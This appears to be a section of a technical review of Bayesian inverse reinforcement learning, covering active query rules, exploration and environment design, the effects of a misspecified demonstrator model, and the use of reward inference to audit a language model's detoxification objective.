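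Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a rule for whole trajectories in 2023. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner averages its predictions of the demonstrator's behaviour over the posterior to get a single policy, $\hat\pi$. It then adds up the entropy of the predicted actions along a trajectory:

$$\alpha(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{s_t\in\tau} H\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\;\Big|\; s_0\Big].$$

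An action can be hard to predict because the learner doesn't know the reward or because the demonstrator chooses at random. The entropy is the sum of the two:

$$H(a) = I(a; R) + \mathbb{E}_R\big[H(a\mid R)\big].$$

At the original fork with equal priors, the entropy of 1.00 bits consists of 0.46 bits of information about the reward and 0.54 bits of noise. At a fork between two dry roads of equal length, the entropy is also 1 bit, but all of it is noise, because locals are equally likely to take either road regardless of how they feel about mud.

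Bajgar and colleagues built a grid that makes the rule fail completely. One corner is a "jail" that nobody can leave, so its five actions are equally good and the demonstrator chooses among them at random. The entropy there is 2.3 bits per step, the highest possible with five actions, and no demonstration can lower it. The learner asks for a demonstration from the jail every time and never learns anything about the rest of the grid.

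### Information about the reward

The obvious repair is to remove the noise and keep only the information. Reward-EIG, where EIG stands for expected information gain, does this for whole trajectories:

$$\alpha(s_0) = I(\tau; R \mid s_0, D) = \mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid R,s_0}\big[\log P(\tau\mid R,s_0) - \log P(\tau\mid s_0,D)\big].$$

This is the information about $m$ in the first table for a single choice at a fork, and it is zero for the jail. The learner estimates this quantity by sampling Q-values from the posterior, simulating demonstrations from them, and comparing each demonstration's probability under its own sample with its probability under the posterior as a whole.

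Reward-EIG is the right score for someone who wants to know the reward, but it suits a learner that needs a policy less well because it counts all information about the reward equally. At the two forks, it gives a higher score to the query about the certain slip, even though that query leaves the higher expected regret. In a larger environment, a learner using Reward-EIG might measure precisely how bad lava is after it has already decided to avoid it.

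Measuring information about the policy's total regret doesn't work either. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, while two others are worth 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Each risky action is worth −25 on average, so the learner takes the safe one. Its regret is then certain to be 50, so no query could provide information about the regret, even though a query could reveal which action is worth 50.

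### PAC-EIG

PAC-EIG avoids this problem by comparing the learner's action with each alternative separately. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mentioned earlier that regret is at most $\epsilon$ with posterior probability of at least $1-\delta$. For each state $s$ and alternative action $a$, the rule considers the loss

$$\max\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}$$

and gives it one of three labels:

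- correct, if the loss is zero;
- approximately correct, if it is positive but below $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$;
- not correct, if it is $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ or more.

The score of a query is the expected information that the demonstration gives about all these labels together. In the example with the safe action, the labels for the two risky actions are uncertain, so a query there has a positive score. While it is still querying, the learner follows the policy that takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state.

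A variant called $\nu$PAC-EIG first multiplies each loss by $\nu(s)$, the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit the state, so mistakes in states the policy rarely reaches count for little. The learner in the first table never visits the fork with the certain slip, so this variant scores each query by the information it gives about which road is better at the original fork. The scores are 0.42 bits for the original fork and 0.23 bits for the fork with the certain slip, so the learner asks about the original fork.

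Bajgar and colleagues prove that a learner using PAC-EIG will eventually have a PAC policy. The argument has three steps.

1. A policy's regret is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its largest immediate regret. If the probability that regret exceeds $\epsilon$ is more than $\delta$, there must be a state where the policy's action loses at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ with probability at least $\delta/|\mathcal S|$.
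2. The policy's action in that state also has a probability of at least $1/|\mathcal A|$ of being optimal, because the learner chose the action most likely to be optimal. If it is optimal, a Boltzmann demonstrator takes it at least as often as any alternative. If some alternative is better by $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, the demonstrator takes that alternative at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$ times as often. The two possibilities predict different behaviour, so one observation gives an expected information gain of at least

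$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\min} = \frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4\,|\mathcal A|^2(|\mathcal A|-1)^3\,|\mathcal S|}.$$

3. The labels have finite entropy to begin with, at most $\ln 3\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ when the labels for all possible policies are counted. Since every query removes at least the minimum on average, the expected number of queries is at most

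$$\frac{4\ln 3\;|\mathcal A|^3(|\mathcal A|-1)^4\,|\mathcal S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}.$$

The guarantee is very loose. One of their experiments used 10-by-10 grids with five actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$. The initial entropy is then at most about 2,200 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) and the minimum gain is $2.4\times10^{-10}$ nats per query, so the bound is $9\times10^{12}$ queries. With four actions, it would be $1.5\times10^{12}$. In the experiment, $\nu$PAC-EIG reached a PAC policy with zero true regret within 50 queries.

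The researchers don't claim that the bound is tight, and they value it mainly as proof that the learner can't get stuck as it does in the jail. They describe it as the first regret bound for active learning from noisy demonstrators. Melo and Lopes (2013) had already proved a sample bound for active inverse reinforcement learning, using a different query rule, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

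### How the rules compared

In the jail environment, both information-gain rules found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs, while the action-entropy rule learned nothing useful.

The 10-by-10 grids had only two possible starting states, so much of each grid hardly mattered. $\nu$PAC-EIG had much lower regret than Reward-EIG or the VaR rule. Plain PAC-EIG performed about as well as Reward-EIG and the VaR rule, so the improvement came from weighting by visits. One likely reason is that each policy has 400 labels on such a grid, while the learner had only about 500 posterior samples. Nearly every sample would have its own pattern of labels, so the labels would identify the sampled reward, and the estimated score would match that of Reward-EIG. Weighting by visits marks most losses in rarely visited states as approximately correct, which lets many samples share a pattern.

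Every cell in these grids had an independent reward, and Lopes and colleagues saw no benefit from choosing queries when rewards were independent. But with two starting states, a learner can save many queries by ignoring cells that the policy won't visit.

On 8-by-8 grids where every cell was an equally likely start, the information-gain rules and the VaR rule performed about equally well at both learning the reward and reducing regret. The VaR rule therefore looks like a good default, since it is simple and has a natural stopping point, and its known failure makes learning somewhat less efficient but doesn't prevent it. $\nu$PAC-EIG seems most worthwhile when the learner will use only a small part of the environment.

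### Active learning with an approximate posterior

All of these rules depend on the learner's posterior representing its uncertainty accurately. If the posterior is overconfident, the rules may give low scores to the queries that would correct it.

Bajgar and colleagues tested this with QVIRL, their variational method, on random 8-by-8 grids. The learner used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 starting states and received five steps of behaviour from each. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, whose samples are close to exact. AVRIL, which had been badly overconfident in the calibration test, did much worse and stopped improving after 10 queries. AVRIL also has no distribution over Q-values, so the researchers had to sample rewards from its posterior and solve a planning problem for each one to compute the scores.

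They then tried QVIRL on the Lunar Lander task, where planning for every sample would be impractical. The learner started with one full demonstration, then repeatedly chose one of 100 candidate states and received a 10-step segment from the demonstrator. Over 10 runs, both Reward-EIG and the VaR rule did substantially better than random queries. This is good evidence that active learning can work outside small grids. However, the candidate states came from the demonstrator's own recorded trajectories, so the learner never had to find useful situations itself. They did not test PAC-EIG with QVIRL.

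### Exploring an unknown environment

If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it has to divide its effort between learning about the demonstrator and learning about the environment. It may also have to travel to a distant state before it can ask about it. Lindner and colleagues designed the AceIRL method for this situation. The learner moves through the environment, and at each state it observes where its action leads and what the demonstrator would have done.

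After $n$ visits to a state and action, the error in the inferred reward is at most some amount $C_h(s,a)$ with high probability, and $C_h$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. This single number covers both the error from the transitions and the error from the demonstrator's policy. To decide where to go, the simpler version of AceIRL adds up the uncertainty along possible routes:

$$E_h(s,a) = \min\Big((H-h)R_{\max},\;\; C_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} E_{h+1}(s',a')\Big).$$

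This is a Bellman equation with uncertainty in place of reward, so an ordinary planner can find the most uncertain route. The full version also predicts how much the uncertainty will fall during the next batch of episodes and considers only policies that could still be optimal. The table shows how many samples each method needed before its regret fell below 40% of the worst possible policy's regret, averaged over 50 runs in two simulated environments.

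| Method | Four Paths | Double Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| Simple AceIRL, new plan every 50 episodes | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| Full AceIRL, new plan every 50 episodes | 10,780 | 11,580 |
| Full AceIRL, new plan every 200 episodes | 16,160 | 20,400 |
| Sampling any state at will | 1,900 | 1,980 |

The simple version of AceIRL did worse than random exploration in Four Paths. In three smaller environments, full AceIRL had little or no advantage over random exploration. The last row shows how much of the number of samples needed is due to the agent having to travel.

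AceIRL assumes an optimal demonstrator, which seriously limits its use with noisy data. It treats any action the demonstrator ever takes as optimal. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability, so with enough data the method would rule out all rewards except those that make every action equally good.

### Changing the environment

No choice of starting state can resolve an ambiguity that comes from the environment. The commuter's choices fit the boots reward and the road reward equally well, so if these were the only two candidates, every query rule above would score another day on the same roads as zero. To tell the two rewards apart, the learner needs demonstrations on different roads.

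Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration from a set $\mathcal T$. It picks the one where even the best policy for its current beliefs has the highest expected regret:

$$\max_{T\in\mathcal T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

If this maximum is zero, the posterior mean reward gives an optimal policy in every environment in the set, and the learner can stop. The rule also avoids impossible environments, such as a maze with no way through, because no policy there does better than any other and the regret is close to zero.

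Suppose the learner gives equal probability to the commuter's two rewards and can change the chance that the short road leaves muddy boots.

| Chance of muddy boots | Lowest expected regret | Information from one day's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.04 bits |
| 0.6 | 3.25 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.29 bits |

The rule correctly rejects the original roads. But it ranks chances of 0.6 and 1 equally, even though a day's choice is nearly four times as informative at 1. Regret measures how much the learner would gain from knowing the reward, not how clearly a noisy demonstrator will reveal it. A learner could use an information-gain score to break such ties.

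Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the rule in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The learner could move obstacles between rounds and received two demonstrations per maze. After three mazes chosen by the rule, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the demonstrator kept going to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. Randomly placed obstacles also failed to reveal all the goals and sometimes blocked the demonstrator's way completely.

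For larger tasks, they combined the idea with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a neural-network method that produces a single reward estimate. They used a separate estimate from each environment in place of the posterior. Every learner received 50 demonstrations, then trained a policy with its inferred reward in 10 new environments. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100. The last three tasks involve moving a simulated body, with changes to gravity and body shape.

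| Environments demonstrated | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the rule | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| Chosen at random | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| One only | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |

In Hopper and HalfCheetah, seeing several environments helped, but choosing them carefully worked no better than choosing them at random. The rule had higher averages than random choice in the maze and Swimmer, but the standard errors (the figures after ±) are too large for either difference to be conclusive. In the maze, more demonstrations from a single environment brought no significant improvement.

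### Asking for judgements instead of demonstrations

Sometimes a person can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it. The learner can then show two trajectories and ask which is better, as Sadigh and colleagues did in 2017. Bajgar and colleagues note that such a comparison generally provides less information than a demonstration. The answer provides at most 1 bit, while a demonstrated trajectory contains many choices.

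A comparison, however, can describe an outcome directly, so the learner doesn't have to wait for it to happen by chance. Suppose the learner asks a local with $\beta = 1$ to compare a clean trip on the long road with a muddy trip on the short one. Under the preference model used in Bayesian REX, the answer provides 0.63 bits of information about $m$, the same as a demonstration at the fork where everyone slips, but the learner doesn't have to find or build such a fork.

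*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests another kind of query that takes the person little effort. The learner runs its own policy from the state with the highest VaR, and the person marks which parts of the trajectory are good and which are bad. On 8-by-8 grids, this reduced regret faster than showing trajectories from random states. An earlier method that chooses trajectories by information gain learned more from each critique. However, it took 866 seconds per round, compared with 0.01 seconds for the VaR rule, so it is impractical when a person is waiting for the next question.

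## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every posterior discussed so far depends on a behavioural model, the assumed rule that connects a demonstrator's reward to their choices. Each posterior spreads probability over rewards but assigns none to the possibility that the rule is false. The calibration tests described earlier could not reveal this problem because their simulated demonstrators followed the rule.

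Collecting more data doesn't close the gap either. Let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrator's actual policy and $\pi_R$ the policy that the model predicts for reward $R$. As the number of choices $n$ grows, the odds between two candidate rewards change at a steady rate:

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)} \;\to\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{R_2}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{R_1}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The odds increasingly favour the reward with the closer predictions, whether or not it is the true one. The posterior therefore narrows around the best-fitting reward.

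### A traveller who overestimates the risk

Suppose $m = 5$ and $\beta = 1$ at the original fork, so the short road is better by 0.5. But the locals believe the chance of slipping is 0.6, when it is actually 0.3. To them the difference is $2 - 0.6 \times 5 = -1$, and they take the short road on only 27% of trips.

A learner that assumes the locals know the true chance solves $2 - 0.3m = -1$ for the penalty and gets $m = 10$. The table shows its approximate posterior with a flat prior and typical data.

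| Trips seen | Posterior for $m$ | Probability that the short road is better |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 ± 1.5 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 ± 0.75 | 0.000005 |
| 10,000 | 10 ± 0.08 | practically 0 |

After 100 trips, the learner has copied the locals' mistake and become certain of it, so the VaR bound on the long road's regret is 0 at level 0.95, although the true regret is 0.5.

Comparing predicted choices with observed ones would not reveal the problem, because $m = 10$ predicts the observed 27% exactly. If the learner were limited to penalties of 0, 5 and 20, it would choose the correct value, 5, by luck, because 5 fits best of the three. But it would predict 62% short trips, and the gap from the observed 27% would be a clear warning that something in the model is wrong. A flexible reward can fit the data despite an error in the model that a more restricted reward would expose.

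### A test with the wrong $\beta$

Brown and Niekum tested their VaR bound on simulated demonstrators who did not follow the Boltzmann model. At each step, the demonstrator took an optimal action with probability 0.8 and a random action with probability 0.2, regardless of how much reward the random action lost. They then computed the bound with several assumed values of $\beta$ and checked it against the true regret over 200 repetitions.

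With $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and tighter than the bound from feature counts. Raising $\beta$ to 50 made them even tighter, but they were then often below the true regret. That value is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrations.

A high $\beta$ can cause this by making small mistakes very unlikely under the model. If a random step has a Q-value 0.1 below the best action's, the model makes it 37% as likely as the best action at $\beta = 10$, but only 0.7% as likely at $\beta = 50$. At the higher value, the learner responds to such a step by giving more weight to rewards under which the step loses almost nothing, and under those rewards other mistakes may also appear to lose little value. Brown and Niekum remove duplicate state-action pairs, which could make this worse because one mistake in a state then counts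 as much as many correct choices there.

When bounding regret, assuming a $\beta$ that is somewhat too low seems safer than assuming one that is too high. The bound is a little looser, but the learner is less likely to treat the demonstrator's mistakes as preferences.

### Estimating the errors from the data

Brown and Niekum left the choice of $\beta$ for a particular demonstrator to future work. They mention that Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) learned it with expectation maximisation, a method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. That work used many demonstrations of differing quality. It was an open question whether a similar approach would work with a few demonstrations of similar quality.

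One obstacle is that $\beta$ is confounded with the scale of the reward. Knowing the unit of reward removes this obstacle only if the type of error is also known. For example, suppose a local must choose between two dry roads of 2 and 4 steps. A Boltzmann local with $\beta = 1$ takes the shorter one on 88% of trips, but so does an inattentive local who picks at random on 24% of trips and otherwise takes the shorter one.

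A second dry fork, where one road is 4 steps longer, would distinguish the Boltzmann local from the inattentive one. The Boltzmann local errs there on 2% of trips, while the inattentive local still errs on 12%. The learner needs enough trips to tell these rates apart and must assume that people are equally careful at both forks.

Identifying which individual steps were lapses is harder because the answer depends on the reward, so the learner has to infer the lapses and the penalty together. If $m = 20$, every short trip the inattentive local takes past the mud is a lapse, but only 14% of them are if $m = 0$.

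Even a perfect estimate of $\beta$ would not stop the learner from misjudging $m$ when the locals overestimate the chance of slipping. The learner would correctly infer $\beta = 1$ from their choices between dry roads and still conclude that $m = 10$. To correct that error, it has to learn other parts of the locals' decision rule as well as the noise. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate, they found significant practical difficulties.

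### Why simplicity is not enough

A learner might also infer the reward and the whole decision rule together, choosing the simplest combination that fits the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this fails even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state. They call the decision rule a planner, which is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy.

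Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy. Suppose someone always takes the long road.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best road | −1 per step, −20 for mud |
| Chooses the worst road | +1 per step, +20 for mud |
| Takes the long road whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Maximises immediate reward only | 1 for choosing the long road, 0 for the short one |

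Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. Any such program contains enough information to produce the policy, and the last two rows need little more than that, so they are among the simplest explanations. The second row is about as simple as the first, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions. These results hold up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and they assume a language in which operations like this reversal are short.

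They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the degenerate ones. They support this by pointing to how much detail a realistic account of human error needs. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their own minds about it.

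This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping because observing the person in more environments may not resolve it. The first two rows predict the same behaviour in every environment, but their rewards are opposites, so a machine that optimised the wrong reward would seek out mud.

The argument applies to a learner that assumes only simplicity, and every practical method assumes more. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people routinely infer each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. It rules out the person who always chooses the worst road, but the learner cannot confirm from behaviour alone that ruling this person out is correct.

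Evidence about how a person reached a decision could help. In the paper's example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and have judged her chances from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and have judged his hand from his confidence. Her action is the same either way, but the calculations differ. An observer would still have to know how to interpret the steps of her thinking.

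### Which errors are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before a learner with unlimited data reaches a wrong conclusion. They distinguish recovering the ranking of all policies from recovering only the optimal ones.

| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the full ranking | Departures that preserve the optimal policies |
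|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | A different $\beta$ | Any rule that gives every action some probability and optimal actions the most |
| Maximum causal entropy | A different weight on entropy | No simple description |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Brown and Niekum's test does not contradict this. Their demonstrator belongs in the last column of the first row, so a learner with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward would find an optimal policy. But the test used limited demonstrations and a bound on regret, which depends on how much reward mistakes lose. The weights also had a fixed total, so they could not shrink to compensate for a high $\beta$. The locals who overestimate the risk fall outside the table because their most frequent choice is the worse road.

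Errors in the discount factor or transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities differ at all from the demonstrator's, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be at a distance below 0.5 from the true one. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the rewards, after removing the parts that don't affect the ranking. Both results cover the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

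The commuter example shows how a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9. Muddy boots reduce the reward by $m$ per day, and each trip on the short road reduces it by an extra $u$. To fit the observed choices, the learner needs $0.267m + u = 1.35$, when the true relation is $0.27m + u = 1.35$. Even if it gets $m$ right, it will get $u$ wrong. The last column shows the result if it then plans with the correct discount factor.

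| True $m$ | True $u$ | Inferred $u$ | True advantage of short road | Inferred advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.65 | 0.635 |
| 1,000 | −268.65 | −265.65 | 0.65 | −2.35 |

In the first row the error hardly matters. In the second, the commuter's enormous dislike of muddy boots and enormous liking for the short road almost cancel, so a small error in the discount factor reverses the ranking. The theorem allows for such rewards because it covers every possible reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward stays in the permitted set. A prior that makes huge, offsetting preferences improbable is an informal version of this restriction.

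They also prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees a good ranking after an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy. At the fork, a local who takes the short road on 50.25% of trips prefers it by 0.01, and one who takes it on 49.75% prefers the long road by 0.01. Confusing the two reverses the ranking, which gives the maximum distance of 1, but the regret is only 0.01. The distance ignores scale, so a reversal that loses a great deal would get the same score. The theorem is therefore less worrying for someone who cares about regret and trusts the unit of reward.

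A more accurate behavioural model does not always solve the problem. Human choices often fit hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who receives a reward of $-1$ for buying a gym membership, $-16$ for exercising and $30$ from the later benefits. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$ at the start, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so they go home. Skalse and Abate show that even a learner that models such people correctly generally cannot infer enough about the reward to identify the optimal policy.

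### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and under every reward. Every recorded action is also the one this demonstrator was most likely to take. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

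The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since a real person's habits don't depend on which actions later end up in a data set.

They then prove a bound under a stronger assumption. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the maximum likelihood estimate under the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$. If the logarithms of both the true and assumed choice probabilities curve downwards in $\theta$ by at least $c$ everywhere, then

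$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

with both policies evaluated at the true reward. Halving the divergence between the model and the person halves the limit on the squared error. They also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the person's error about the transition probabilities or discount factor.

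Whether the bound is useful depends on $c$. For the locals who believe in a 0.6 chance of slipping, the divergence at the true penalty is 0.257. If $m$ must lie between 0 and 10, $c$ is about 0.0064 and the bound allows an error of 9, compared with the actual error of 5. If $m$ can be as high as 20, choices near the upper end are so predictable that $c$ is almost zero, and the bound allows an error of 177, far larger than the range of $m$.

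Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in three small gridworlds and a continuous version of Lunar Lander, giving simulated demonstrators false beliefs about the environment. They also tried short-sighted demonstrators in the gridworlds and half-trained ones in Lunar Lander. Small divergences went with small reward errors in all of these experiments. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers changed the assumed model from a near-optimal player to a blend with more and more of the imitation policy.

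This is good evidence that inference need not fail badly when the model is slightly wrong, but the test was easy. Only the landing pad's position, a single number, was unknown, and each improved model was a step directly towards the correct one. A psychologist who adds one bias to a model may leave out another that offsets it.

Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward and that the distance between parameters is a poor guide to how rewards rank policies. Hong and colleagues partly agree, pointing out that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, so performance can't be bounded without knowing the environment the machine will act in.

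Large errors in the model of the demonstrator can harm inference. Chan and colleagues compared learners that knew a simulated demonstrator's type of irrationality with learners that always assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 10$. On random MDPs and a driving task, the wrong assumption damaged inference far more than the irrationality did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a nearby reward because a better one lay beyond the few steps it could plan. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the distant reward could not be much better.

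### Better models and other kinds of evidence

One reply is to measure how people err and build the results into the model. Researchers have done this for hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk. Reddy and colleagues inferred people's beliefs about how a system responds to their actions, and Hong and colleagues report that this made the inferred rewards more accurate. At the fork, asking locals what they believe the slip probability is would let the learner replace 0.3 with 0.6 and recover $m = 5$.

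Skalse and Abate also suggest combining demonstrations with other sources of data, which can help when different errors affect each source. Suppose the learner again asks locals to compare a clean trip on the long road with a muddy trip on the short one. The slip has already happened in the muddy trip, so beliefs about its probability don't affect the answers. With $m = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, a hundred answers would give $m$ to within about 0.5. The learner could then infer from the 27% share in the roadside data that locals believe the slip probability is 0.6.

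That inference needs a model of how people answer comparisons, and this model may also be wrong. People may exaggerate how much they mind mud when asked. But a learner with both the comparisons and the choices at the fork can at least notice when the two imply different penalties. The choices alone fit $m = 10$ perfectly, so they give no evidence of an error.

### Auditing a language model

The demonstrator can also be a machine. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer what objective a language model acquired in training. They trained a second version of each ordinary language model they studied to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. In most cases, this reduced the rate of toxic continuations of high-risk prompts from 12–26% to 2% or less.

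Both versions then continued the same prompts. The auditing method treats the trained version's text as preferred to the original's and infers a linear reward from the pairs, using the same preference formula as Bayesian REX. The features come from the language model's internal representation of the text. A variational method approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. The data arrive in five rounds, and each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior.

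The method treats each reply as a single step, so there are no random transitions to distort the inferred reward, and potential shaping reduces to a constant. However, the method cannot describe objectives that a model pursues over a long conversation or a series of actions.

The preference formula has some justification here. Training rewarded non-toxic text and penalised departures from the original model. If such training reaches its optimum, the odds that a given text in a pair came from the trained version depend on the difference in reward, as the formula assumes. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the formula holds only approximately.

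Bou and colleagues tested the method on detoxification and on a second task whose training reward came from a model that scores helpfulness. The middle row of the table gives the probability that the inferred reward ranks a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one.

| | Detoxification, 1B model | Detoxification, 8B model | Helpfulness, 1B model | Helpfulness, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
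| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Good text ranked above bad | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log determinant of posterior covariance | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

The 1B and 8B models have about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The inferred reward clearly captures something about toxicity, especially in the larger model. The results for helpfulness are weaker and hardly improve with size.

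The last row measures the posterior's volume, and a lower number means a smaller volume. Bou and colleagues treat its steady fall over the five rounds as evidence that the method is removing ambiguity about the objective. But the shrinkage follows from the mathematics. At the optimum of their variational method, the variance of weight $j$ after a round satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{old}}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[P_i(1-P_i)\big]\,\Delta\phi_{ij}^2.$$

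$P_i$ is the predicted probability of the preference in pair $i$, $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ is the difference between the two texts on feature $j$, and $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$. No term in the sum can be negative, so the posterior can only narrow, whatever the data contain. If someone swapped the labels in every pair, the mean would change sign but the variances would stay the same, so the posterior would be just as narrow around the opposite objective.

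Treating the weights as independent also hides ambiguity. Suppose a learner used this approximation for the commuter, with prior standard deviations of 10 for both $m$ and $u$. After 10,000 days, its posterior standard deviation for $m$ would be about 0.08. Under the exact posterior, it would still be about 9.7, because the choices determine only $0.27m + u$.

The paper's experiment on the 1B detoxification task also supports this. Going from one round to five reduced the log determinant from −196 to −897, but the share of pairs ranked correctly fell slightly, from 76.0% to 75.2%. Performance on single texts improved from 0.80 to 0.83. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether data arrive together or in rounds, so the rounds themselves cannot have removed any ambiguity.

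The method is more useful for flagging unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected texts with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. Variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, much of it because the variance of a linear reward grows with the size of the features. High variance is a good reason to distrust the inferred reward on an unfamiliar prompt, but the reward can still be wrong on a familiar prompt where the variance is low.

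Stronger evidence comes from retraining the original model with the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became less toxic about as quickly as it did when trained with the classifier. The later rewards therefore work as training signals for this task. The researchers could make this comparison because they had chosen the true objective themselves, but an auditor who did not know the objective would have no such run to compare against.
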